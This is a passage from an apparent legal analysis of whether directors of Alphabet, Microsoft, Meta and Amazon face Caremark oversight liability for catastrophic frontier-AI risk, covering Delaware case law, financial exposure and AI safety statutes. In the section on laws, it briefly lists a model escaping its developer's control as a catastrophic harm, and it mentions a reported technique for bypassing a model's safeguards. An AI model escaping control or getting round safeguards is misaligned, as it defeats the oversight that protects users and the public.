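On business risk, he noted that Allen's *Caremark* opinion called for systems that inform directors about "business performance" as well as legal compliance, which suggests that the duty may cover both. He did not have to decide whether it does, because the stockholders' own complaint described a board that kept itself informed. Even if the duty exists, he wrote, a court can't judge how much risk was appropriate. A plaintiff would have to show that the directors consciously had no system for monitoring risk or consciously ignored signs of risks that were "facially improper, and not just ex-post ill-advised or even bone-headed".

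By this reasoning, releasing a frontier model after limited testing would be a business decision if no law required more, and directors who kept themselves informed about the testing would be fairly safe from liability. The comparison with banks is imperfect, however. When Chandler wrote that "even catastrophic losses" do not show misconduct, he meant money lost by a company whose stockholders stood to gain from the same risks. In a catastrophe with mass casualties, most of the harm would fall on people who had never agreed to the risk, a difference neither opinion addresses. Chandler's warning about hindsight would still apply, but his argument about risk and return would be less convincing.

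### Cybersecurity at Marriott and SolarWinds

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison to catastrophic AI risk because many businesses within a company can depend on the same computer systems, and a failure can harm large numbers of outsiders. In two suits over major hacks, the Court of Chancery recognized the importance of cybersecurity risk but dismissed the claims.

Marriott bought Starwood, a rival hotel company, for $13 billion in September 2016. Hackers had been in Starwood's network since 2014, and Marriott did not discover them until September 2018. The breach exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests.

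Marriott's directors ranked cybersecurity as the company's biggest risk for 2016 and its second biggest for 2017, but they did not order a specific review of Starwood's cybersecurity before Marriott bought Starwood. In February 2017 they learned that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standards or to encrypt card data throughout the payment process.

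In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Arne M. Sorenson*, Will (2021) dismissed the stockholder's suit. The claims about the period before Marriott bought Starwood came too late. For the later period, she found that the board and its audit committee had regularly heard about cybersecurity, and that the company had hired outside consultants and planned to move Starwood's systems to Marriott's standards. The claim that the board lacked a reporting system therefore failed. The board had ranked cybersecurity as a high risk, but this did not help the stockholder because the directors had also set up ways to monitor it.

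The red-flag claim depended on whether the directors knew that Marriott was violating the law. The stockholder pointed to Starwood's failure to require the card industry's standards, but companies' contracts with financial institutions impose those standards, not the law. The stockholder also cited the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the commission uses to demand reasonable data security. Will replied that the complaint did not allege that the directors knew what the commission required or that Marriott was falling short of it.

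Marriott may well have broken the law in another way. In a separate case, a federal court in Maryland had let customers pursue claims that the company violated state law by waiting more than two months to tell them about the breach. This possible violation was not enough to sustain the derivative suit, because Will saw no sign that the directors had acted in bad faith over the delay.

Will described cybersecurity as increasingly "a central compliance risk deserving of board level monitoring" at companies of all kinds, but she did not call it mission critical at Marriott. She contrasted the risks in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases with cybersecurity, a serious risk that spans industries. In a passage quoted by The D&O Diary (2021), she distinguished between "a flawed effort and a deliberate failure to act" and observed that Marriott was the victim of a crime, not the perpetrator.

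The SolarWinds case looked more promising for stockholders. SolarWinds made software for managing computer systems and had no other source of revenue. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, its main product. The attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. SolarWinds's share price fell almost 40%.

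The full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack. Two of its committees were responsible for the subject, but the complaint described only one briefing, in February 2019. One committee planned another discussion for January 2020 but never held it. The company had also been using the password "solarwinds123", which an outsider reported to its technology staff in November 2019.

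Glasscock also decided *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022) in the Delaware Court of Chancery. He wrote that cybersecurity, "for online service providers, is mission critical," but he dismissed the suit.

Nothing in the complaint suggested that the directors knew about the password. The 2019 briefing had described a general threat but included no request for board action. Glasscock also accepted that both committees were genuine. In his view, poor communication between a working committee and the full board is not the same as having no reporting system.

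The stockholders also cited industry-wide warnings from government agencies and private companies. Glasscock presumed that ignoring these was bad practice but did not think it showed a bad-faith failure to oversee SolarWinds in particular. He and Chandler both gave little weight to public warnings that did not concern wrongdoing or a specific problem at the company. On this approach, an internal report about a company's own AI model would be much better evidence than the many public warnings of AI catastrophes.

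The board set up a technology and cybersecurity committee in January 2021, within weeks of discovering the attack. The stockholders called this an admission that its earlier oversight had failed. Glasscock did not treat it as a sign of disloyalty. That is sensible, because doing so would discourage boards from improving their oversight after a disaster.

One briefing in 26 months is very little oversight for a mission critical risk, especially at a company whose entire business was software. The committees partly explain the contrast with Blue Bell, whose board had no committee that dealt with food safety. It also mattered that the plaintiffs could not identify a law that SolarWinds had broken. The SEC's 2018 guidance covered what companies should disclose, not how they should protect their systems, and the New York Stock Exchange's guide to cybersecurity was not binding. Glasscock wrote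 that lacking a system for monitoring a particular risk does not by itself prove bad faith, and that this distinction matters more when the risk lies outside positive law.

The trial judge in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* left open whether the duty of oversight covers business risk, and he did not hold that every oversight claim needs a legal violation. He dismissed the suit because the complaint did not support an inference of bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal on May 17, 2023 (Valihura, 2023).

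### What a legal violation adds

A risk can be central to an entire company, and even be called "mission critical," without giving stockholders a viable oversight claim. Subprime lending at Citigroup threatened the whole bank, and cybersecurity was essential to everything SolarWinds sold, but courts dismissed the oversight claims in both cases.

Directors may choose among lawful risks, so how much to spend on security or how long to test a model is a matter of judgment until a statute sets a minimum. Once a statute does, proof that directors knew of a violation and did nothing is strong evidence of bad faith. Knowledge of a large but lawful risk is much weaker evidence, because companies routinely take such risks.

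A violation can also connect the board to the loss. If a company breaks safety rules and its product then harms people, the loss follows from company conduct that the board could have tried to stop. The connection is less clear when criminals cause the loss. Glasscock doubted that it was close enough in the SolarWinds case, and noted that earlier decisions on this point dealt almost entirely with illegal acts by the company itself.

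A plaintiff therefore faces a trade-off in describing frontier AI as a component of every business. This description ties more of the company's revenue to the models, which helps show that the risk is central. But it also makes the risk look like cybersecurity, a general hazard that a board can assign to an existing committee and hear about occasionally. Describing a frontier model as a distinct product makes the business at stake look smaller, but it may let the plaintiff point to a specific legal duty.

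Glasscock's doubt about outsiders' crimes could matter for AI, since some of the feared catastrophes would begin with someone using a model to build a weapon or attack computer networks. SolarWinds' own product carried the malicious code to its customers, and he still saw the company as a victim. An AI company could make much the same argument if thieves stole its model and used it in an attack.

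The argument would be harder to make if the attacker were an ordinary customer using the model as sold. That situation is closer to AmerisourceBergen's opioid business, where the company had a legal duty to watch for suspicious orders, so monitoring its customers' behavior was part of its own compliance. An AI company would be in a similar position only if a statute required it to guard against misuse of its models.

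## How much of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon depends on frontier AI

None of the four companies reports frontier AI as a separate business. Alphabet and Amazon sell models to businesses through cloud divisions that also rent out storage and ordinary computing. Microsoft puts cloud services, office software and AI in one segment, and Meta books almost all its revenue as advertising. A plaintiff trying to show that frontier models are central to one of these companies therefore has to use an indirect measure, and the result depends heavily on which measure they choose.

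### Sales, profits, investment and orders

The table uses results for July to September 2026. Amazon's figures by segment come from the company itself (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet's and Meta's come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Microsoft's come from AlphaSense's summary of the company's results, *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, which gives rounded profit margins, so Microsoft's profits in the table are approximate. Alphabet's capital spending comes from Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026), and its order backlog from Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Amazon's backlog and quarterly capital spending come from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call.

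| | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $92.3 billion | $64.6 billion | $201.9 billion |
| Operating profit | $40.6 billion | About $46 billion | $13.0 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Segment that sells AI services | Google Cloud | Agents and Infra | None | AWS |
| That segment's share of revenue | 24% | 83% | – | 23% |
| That segment's share of operating profit | 27% | About 88% | – | 63% |
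| Main other business, share of revenue | Search, YouTube and other Google services, 75% | Devices and consumer services, 17% | Advertising, 98% | Mostly retail, 77% |
| Capital spending in cash | $51.4 billion | $39.4 billion | $34.9 billion | $75.9 billion |
| Capital spending as a share of operating cash flow | 122% | 68% | 106% | 125% (twelve months) |
| Signed orders not yet delivered | $568 billion | $677 billion | – | $578 billion |

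Amazon is a good company to examine in full because it publishes profit for every segment. AWS, its cloud division, accounted for $46.0 billion of Amazon's $201.9 billion in sales (23%) and $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion in operating profit (63%). The AWS backlog equals about three years of the division's sales at the current rate. In the twelve months to September, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash, but its free cash flow, the amount left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion. Capital spending net of incentives and asset sales was therefore $210.7 billion, or 125% of operating cash flow. Sales over the same four quarters, summed from this release and the earlier ones from Amazon (2026), were $797.4 billion, so this spending equaled 26% of sales.

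Each of these ratios overstates Amazon's dependence on frontier AI, because AWS also sells a lot of computing unrelated to it. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and that budget includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from several developers, is a closer match. Amazon reports that Fortune 500 companies spend nearly seven times as much on it as they did a year ago, but does not give a revenue figure in its release. If Bedrock brought in $10 billion a year, a number chosen only for illustration, it would account for a little over 1% of Amazon's sales.

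How much of Microsoft appears to depend on frontier AI varies with how the company defines its segments. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* (2025) listed three segments for the quarter to September 2025. Office software and related services made up 43% of revenue, cloud infrastructure 40% and personal computing 18%. A year later Microsoft had two segments, and Agents and Infra, which combines cloud services with office software, made up 83%, though the business itself had changed much less than the segments. Azure, which rents out computing power and access to models, is a narrower measure. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft put Azure's revenue above $100 billion for the year to June, or about 30% of the company's total of more than $331 billion.

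### Why the measures disagree

Frontier AI is growing fast from a small base, so it looks minor when measured by current revenue. It looks dominant when measured by capital spending, which reflects what a company expects customers to buy in several years.

Meta is the extreme case. During the quarter it launched Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "our first frontier model" in the results announcement (Meta, 2026). By that description, Meta has earned nearly all its revenue to date without a frontier model. Yet it expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital in 2026. That is more than half its revenue for the year, which should be about $256 billion based on its fourth-quarter forecast and the nine-month total in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The money is going into data centers and other equipment, some of which also runs Meta's advertising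 systems.

However, a company can spend heavily on something that is not central to its business. Reality Labs, Meta's headset division, lost $4.1 billion in the quarter on revenue of $0.4 billion, and Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. Few people would say that Meta's survival depends on headsets. The AI budget is several times larger, which makes it harder to dismiss as a side project.

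AI can also earn money that a company doesn't record as AI revenue. Google Search now includes AI Overviews, written summaries above the links, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described them as parts of "one seamless search experience". Google counts money from advertisements shown alongside AI answers as search revenue. Search and related products brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, half of Alphabet's total revenue.

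It is unclear how much of that is due to AI. In October Pichai credited AI investments with the fastest growth in search queries in five years, but Gerut reported that growth in search revenue had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. AI might be bringing people to Google, making each search less profitable, or both.

In court, defendants would probably cite direct revenue from models and plaintiffs would cite capital spending. For an oversight claim, the plaintiffs' argument is stronger on one point. Directors who approve spending larger than the company's entire operating cash flow know that frontier AI is important to the company, but their approval doesn't show what they know about its dangers.

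### Needing AI to succeed and being exposed to a catastrophe

Most of these measures describe how much a company needs AI to succeed commercially. Alphabet, for example, has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to Rijo. It has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, and may have to cover data center bills if the tenants fail to pay. If demand for AI collapsed, Alphabet could owe money on these contracts even if no AI model had hurt anyone. The *Citigroup* decision treats that kind of loss as business risk.

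A company's exposure to a catastrophe depends on things other than its AI revenue, including what a model can do, who has access to it and who is legally responsible for it. Meta earns little or nothing directly from Muse Wonder, but if the model contributed to mass casualties, the victims would sue Meta. By contrast, a landlord that rents buildings to AI developers could depend entirely on AI for its business but have little to fear from a lawsuit over what a model did.

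The companies' public statements are little help in drawing this distinction. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity on the October earnings call, and Pichai said in July that it was redefining what was possible in "every part of our business". A plaintiff would quote both remarks, but they show only that AI matters commercially.

In the Clovis case, the company needed a regulator's approval to sell its one drug, so commercial importance and legal compliance were hard to separate. A frontier model can sell well for years with a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused, so a director can infer less about the risk from how vital the product is.

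The two kinds of risk are still connected, because a catastrophe could lead governments to restrict frontier models. The companies would then be left with equipment bought to run those models and contracts to buy more. The more a company has invested in AI, the more such a restriction would cost it. A plaintiff can therefore legitimately cite the capital spending figures, provided the complaint explains how a catastrophe would lead to the restriction.

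### A $10 billion loss and a $100 billion loss

Net income is a poor measure of how much these companies depend on frontier AI because they own shares in AI developers whose value moves sharply. Alphabet gained about $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on holdings that included SpaceX and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). In the third quarter it lost $8.66 billion on its equity securities, and its net income fell 24% from a year earlier even though its operating profit rose 30%.

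The next table therefore uses the latest quarter's operating profit multiplied by four. Meta's figure leaves out a $9.89 billion settlement charge. This method is crude. For Amazon, adding the latest quarter's operating profit to those reported for the three previous quarters gives $104.5 billion for the year, compared with $112 billion in the table.

Equity, a company's assets minus its liabilities, is a rough measure of how large a loss it could absorb. Alphabet's equity was about $387 billion at the end of September 2025, based on the assets and liabilities listed in Game Industry Library (2025). The table gives rounded equity figures for all four companies on that date. These figures are probably too low now, because the companies have since earned large profits and Alphabet raised another $84.8 billion from investors in June 2026.

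| | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit at an annual rate | $162 billion | $185 billion | $92 billion | $112 billion |
| $10 billion loss, share of yearly profit | 6% | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| $100 billion loss, share of yearly profit | 62% | 54% | 109% | 89% |
| Equity, September 2025 | About $390 billion | About $360 billion | About $190 billion | About $370 billion |
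| $10 billion loss, share of equity | 3% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| $100 billion loss, share of equity | 26% | 28% | 52% | 27% |

A $10 billion loss would equal three to six weeks of operating profit at each company. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims by US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, which led to a $9.89 billion charge. Xinhua reported that Meta's operating margin fell to 20%, from 40% a year earlier. Meta still made $9.86 billion of net income in the quarter and raised the lower end of its capital spending forecast.

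If a company caused $1 billion in damage, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and paid for all of it, the cost would be two to four days of operating profit. An event that is catastrophic under California's law can therefore have little effect on the company's accounts.

A $100 billion loss would be serious for all four companies. It would equal more than a year of Meta's operating profit and about half of its 2025 equity. For the others, it would equal between six and eleven months of operating profit and roughly a quarter of their equity. None would be insolvent on these figures, but a company already spending more cash than it brings in might have to borrow, sell shares or cut investment to pay. Microsoft would find it easiest to pay, since its free cash flow was still $18.6 billion in the quarter.

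For comparison, Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on October 28 after its quarterly results disappointed investors, a loss Gerut valued at more than $280 billion. Stockholders, not the company, bore that loss through the share price, so a derivative suit could not recover it.

This table does not show how much a catastrophe would cost one of these companies. Courts might hold the company responsible for only part of the harm, or the claims might exceed $100 billion if many people died. Some laws also tie fines to turnover, so a big company faces larger ones. But only a very large payment would endanger any of these companies, and a plaintiff who claims that this would happen has to explain what would lead to a payment that large.

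### Withdrawing the models

A regulator or court might also order a company to stop offering its models, or the company might withdraw them itself. The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX suggests that taking models off the market could cost a company more than the penalties.

One way to estimate the effect on a cloud business is to suppose it shrank to its size a year earlier. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue would fall from $30.7 billion to $15.2 billion and its operating profit from $11.1 billion to $3.6 billion. Alphabet's total revenue would fall by 12% and its operating profit by 19%. If AWS shrank in the same way, Amazon's sales would fall by about 6% and its operating profit by 23%.

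Losses could be larger than in these cases, because both businesses were already selling AI a year ago and would still bear the cost of new data centers after the revenue was gone. They could also be smaller, because some of the growth came from ordinary computing and customers barred from using models might rent the same machines for something else.

If Alphabet had to withdraw its models, the effect on Google Search would depend heavily on whether rivals had to withdraw theirs too. Google sold search advertising for two decades without AI summaries and could go back to showing links. But an order against Alphabet alone could do more damage than one against the whole industry, because people might leave for ChatGPT and other assistants. David Wagner, a fund manager whom Gerut quoted, described existing fears about search as "AI cannibalizing the franchise". Losing a tenth of its search revenue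 would cost Google $6.3 billion a quarter, or 5% of Alphabet's total revenue.

Meta would probably lose little revenue at first. A year ago, before Muse Wonder existed, its advertising business was already bringing in $50.1 billion a quarter. The systems that choose which advertisements to show may also not count as frontier models, since some laws define frontier models by the computation used in training. An order that covered those systems as well would affect almost all of Meta's revenue. Whether frontier AI is critical to Meta could therefore depend on how a statute defines a frontier model.

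Microsoft sold Word and Excel for decades before it added Copilot, its AI assistant. If Copilot were withdrawn, customers who had paid for AI features would want refunds, but most would still need the software. Microsoft lets customers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so it could manage without one developer's models. Losing all of them would be harder, because Microsoft increasingly charges for AI use on top of subscriptions.

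Amazon is in much the same position. Its stores could operate without frontier models, and AWS could replace one developer's models with another's. The greater danger is to the large orders for computing power that customers have placed with AWS. If OpenAI or Anthropic could no longer sell its models, that developer would need far less computing power and might be unable to pay for what it had ordered.

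None of these withdrawals would close a company the way the listeria recall closed Blue Bell's plants. A strict reading of "mission critical" would cover only the broadest orders, while a looser one would also cover lasting damage to Google Search or AWS. AWS produces a similar share of Amazon's revenue as defense did of Boeing's, but its share of profit is nearly five times what defense's was at Boeing.

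### Models built by other developers

Much of the frontier AI that Microsoft and Amazon sell comes from developers they don't control. In late 2026, the catalog of Amazon's Bedrock service included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, and most business customers to use more than one. Microsoft builds its own models, called MAI, but aims only to approach the leading models' abilities within three to six months of those models' release.

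The companies also own stakes in frontier AI developers. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft had a 27% stake in OpenAI worth $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, according to Parameter. Microsoft's percentage falls if OpenAI issues shares to others, and the stake's value changes with each funding round. The stake reduced Microsoft's reported profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025.

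Microsoft's undelivered orders grew 73% in a year, or by about $286 billion, to $677 billion. OpenAI's commitment would account for most of that increase if Microsoft counted it in full. A large share of Microsoft's future cloud revenue may therefore depend on one customer, which is also one of its largest investments.

Alphabet and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic. Alphabet's gain of about $99 billion covered several holdings, so it does not show what the Anthropic stake is worth. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 alone, equal to more than half of its operating profit that quarter. Google also owns a minority stake in Crux AI, a joint venture, and Alphabet's order backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux.

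A catastrophe involving an outside developer could hurt one of these companies in several ways. If it involved a Claude model running on AWS, Amazon's stake in Anthropic might lose most of its value. Anthropic might cancel orders or fail to pay, and customers might stop using Claude through Bedrock. Victims might also sue Amazon for supplying the model. A stockholder could count all of these as losses to Amazon, but the directors' duty of oversight covers some more fully than others.

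### Marchner v. B. Riley

*Marchner v. Riley* (Will, 2026) is the best recent authority on oversight of outside companies. B. Riley Financial, an investment bank, helped take Franchise Group private in August 2023. Franchise Group ran businesses such as The Vitamin Shoppe, and its leader, Brian Kahn, was a friend of B. Riley's founder. The bank invested $216.5 million in the new parent company. At the same time, it combined earlier loans into a single note of about $201 million with Kahn's investment firm.

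In November 2023 the co-founder of another business, Prophecy Asset Management, pleaded guilty to conspiring to hide $294 million of losses from investors. News reports soon described Kahn as a co-conspirator. Franchise Group went bankrupt a year later, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million.

Michael Marchner, a stockholder, sued B. Riley's directors, claiming that the board had inadequate controls over its dealings with Kahn and had ignored red flags, including Franchise Group's worsening forecasts, downgrades of its debt and weak security for Kahn's loans. The defendants conceded for this motion that three of the nine directors could not judge the suit impartially. Marchner needed to show the same for two more directors but did not.

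Will rejected the reporting-system claim because B. Riley had an active audit committee, outside auditors and lawyers who reported to the committee. Marchner's complaint that these controls were flawed was not enough. She gave four reasons for rejecting the red-flag claim:

- Marchner argued that directors should have known about certain problems, but bad faith requires that they actually knew.
- Bad forecasts and debt downgrades are signs of business risk, not of illegal conduct.
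- The board had responded, hiring one law firm to investigate after the fraud at Prophecy emerged and a second when its auditor asked for an independent review.
- The alleged fraud happened at Prophecy, and directors have no duty to monitor legal compliance inside a separate company.

The last reason matters most for companies that own shares in AI developers. It might be careless not to examine an outside business closely enough, but B. Riley's charter protected its directors from damages for carelessness. Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, reads the decision as covering outside companies, "even those with close financial ties".

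Microsoft's directors could rely on this reasoning if OpenAI broke a safety law and the value of Microsoft's stake collapsed. Alphabet's and Amazon's directors could do the same if Anthropic broke one and their stakes collapsed. The directors would have to show that the developer really is a separate company, unlike AmerisourceBergen's syringe pharmacy, which belonged to AmerisourceBergen itself. They could normally show this if their company held only a minority stake, unless it had some other means of control.

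Arguably, the case was easier to decide than an AI case would be. Prophecy was two steps away from B. Riley, which had invested in Franchise Group and not in Prophecy. Microsoft, by contrast, owns part of OpenAI directly, rents it computing power and sells its models. Will also had three other reasons for the same result. But her statement about separate companies was general, and a plaintiff would struggle to overcome it by relying on a shareholding alone.

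The decision also doesn't protect a company from claims over what it told its own investors. In December 2025 a federal court let securities law claims, which have different requirements, proceed against B. Riley and its founder over alleged failures to disclose Kahn's involvement.

### How hosting and reselling differ from owning shares

A company that sells access to another developer's model has its own customers, contracts and legal duties. If a law requires whoever supplies a model to restrict dangerous uses, Amazon violates it by failing to restrict them on Bedrock, even if another company trained the model. *Marchner* would then help Amazon's directors much less, because the compliance problem would be inside their own company. AmerisourceBergen was in that position when it distributed opioids that other companies manufactured.

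A cloud company that hosts a model may also learn more than an investor does. A shareholder in Anthropic depends largely on what Anthropic chooses to share, while a host may receive abuse reports, see unusual activity on its own machines or hear complaints from customers. How much the host can see depends on the service, because privacy terms may prevent it from looking at what customers do with a model. If managers pass a specific warning to the board, it could become a red flag.

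A cloud company's control over the AI it hosts depends on the arrangement. Amazon is closest to a landlord when Anthropic rents AWS computers to run its own service. When customers use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon provides the access, but Anthropic trained the model. Amazon is also previewing Bedrock Managed Agents, an OpenAI-powered service for building AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. Microsoft builds models into its own product, Copilot, and decides what information and tools they can use. A harmful act by Copilot could therefore come from Microsoft's design as much as from the underlying model.

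Directors would have a reasonable defense even in the Copilot case, because a developer usually knows its model better than any reseller, and a board could decide in good faith to rely on the developer's testing. That decision would be harder to defend if the company's own staff had reported a serious problem with the model, but without such a report it might be no worse than careless.

The defense is even stronger when no law requires the reseller to test or monitor the model, because *Marchner* limits red flags to signs of illegal conduct. A plaintiff suing over a hosted model would therefore need a statute that applies to the company hosting it, not just to the developer that trained it.

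## Laws on catastrophic AI risk and whether they make it a central compliance matter

Directors may take large risks with a company's money, but they may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. The best-known statement of this rule comes from the Massey Energy case, which Boeing's stockholders later invoked. In April 2010 an explosion at the coal company's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey's stockholders said its leaders had treated safety rules as an obstacle to production. They tried to stop Massey's sale to a competitor, which would end their right to sue on its behalf.

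In May 2011 Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, let the sale go ahead. But he thought the claim against the directors would probably survive a motion to dismiss, and he wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." On this reasoning, directors who knowingly have a company profit from illegal conduct are disloyal to it, even if they expect the profits to exceed the fines.

That matters for frontier AI because the American fines are small. By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had each passed a law on the most serious risks from advanced models. The California and EU laws were in force, and New York's was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress had not passed a comparable law.

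### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

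- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also does not count lost share value as property damage, so a fall in the developer's own stock price does not qualify as a catastrophe.

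A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from models they use internally.

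Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Stockholders could still cite a violation in an oversight claim, because that claim rests on the directors' duty to the company. The plaintiff in Marchand, for example, did not need a right to sue under food safety law.

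For such a claim, the most useful part of SB 53 is the duty to follow the framework. Developers used to publish these frameworks voluntarily, but a large developer that fails to follow its own now violates a California statute. This matters because the stockholder in the Marriott case had trouble relying on the card industry's security standards, which were contractual rather than positive law.

Under SB 53, the developer still decides what to commit to. The law sets no maximum level of risk, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Unlike Massey's leaders, who could not rewrite the mine safety laws, a board that finds one of its company's safety rules inconvenient can therefore have the company change it lawfully.

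SB 53 also requires some information to reach directors. A large developer must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers and violations. At least once a quarter, the developer must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors. At Blue Bell, no rule required managers to tell the board about food safety. A board that receives these quarterly reports would have a better defense to a claim that it had no reporting system, but any specific warning in them could become a red flag.

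This duty may not reach the parent company's board, because it covers the directors of "the large frontier developer", which could be a subsidiary. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward the threshold for a large developer, but does not expressly require the developer to send reports to its affiliates' directors.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

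The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, the same thresholds for computation and revenue, and nearly the same framework duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. It has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors.

New York's law also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements, and charges developers for its costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office.

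The statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the requirement to file it sounds like a license. The law gives the office no express power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office's power to write rules may matter more in the long run, because the office could use it to ask for much more information.

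### The EU AI Act

The EU's law covers "systemic risk", which is broader than catastrophic risk. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a systemic risk as one that arises from the most powerful capabilities of general-purpose models, can spread widely, and significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law requires no minimum number of deaths. The online summary *EU AI Act* puts the law's computing threshold at 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's.

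Companies that provide models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay;
- protect the models and the hardware they run on from cyberattacks.

The second EU duty goes further than SB 53 because it requires a provider to reduce the risk regardless of what the provider has promised. SB 53 largely requires a developer to follow its own framework.

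These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed rules on certain high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, but that the Commission went ahead with enforcing the rules for advanced models.

The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101*. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a fine alone would not show that the company's directors had acted in bad faith.

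### Federal orders and proposals in the United States

The Trump administration has rejected licensing for AI models but has also forced two off the market. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary program through which developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that this part does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval before release.

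Ten days later, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, but it considered the software flaws exposed by the technique to be minor. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had discovered the technique and that the models stayed offline for 18 days.

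Such an order is binding, and directors who knowingly had their company defy it would be in the same position as the leaders in *Massey*. But this one arrived without warning and, by Anthropic's account, without details of the security concern. It gave directors little to monitor in advance, so it is weak evidence of a continuing compliance duty.

Frantz Ward goes further and argues that a board with no system for tracking its company's dependence on a single AI model "has a Caremark problem". That seems too strong, because losing a supplier is ordinarily a business risk, like the losses in the Citigroup and B. Riley cases.

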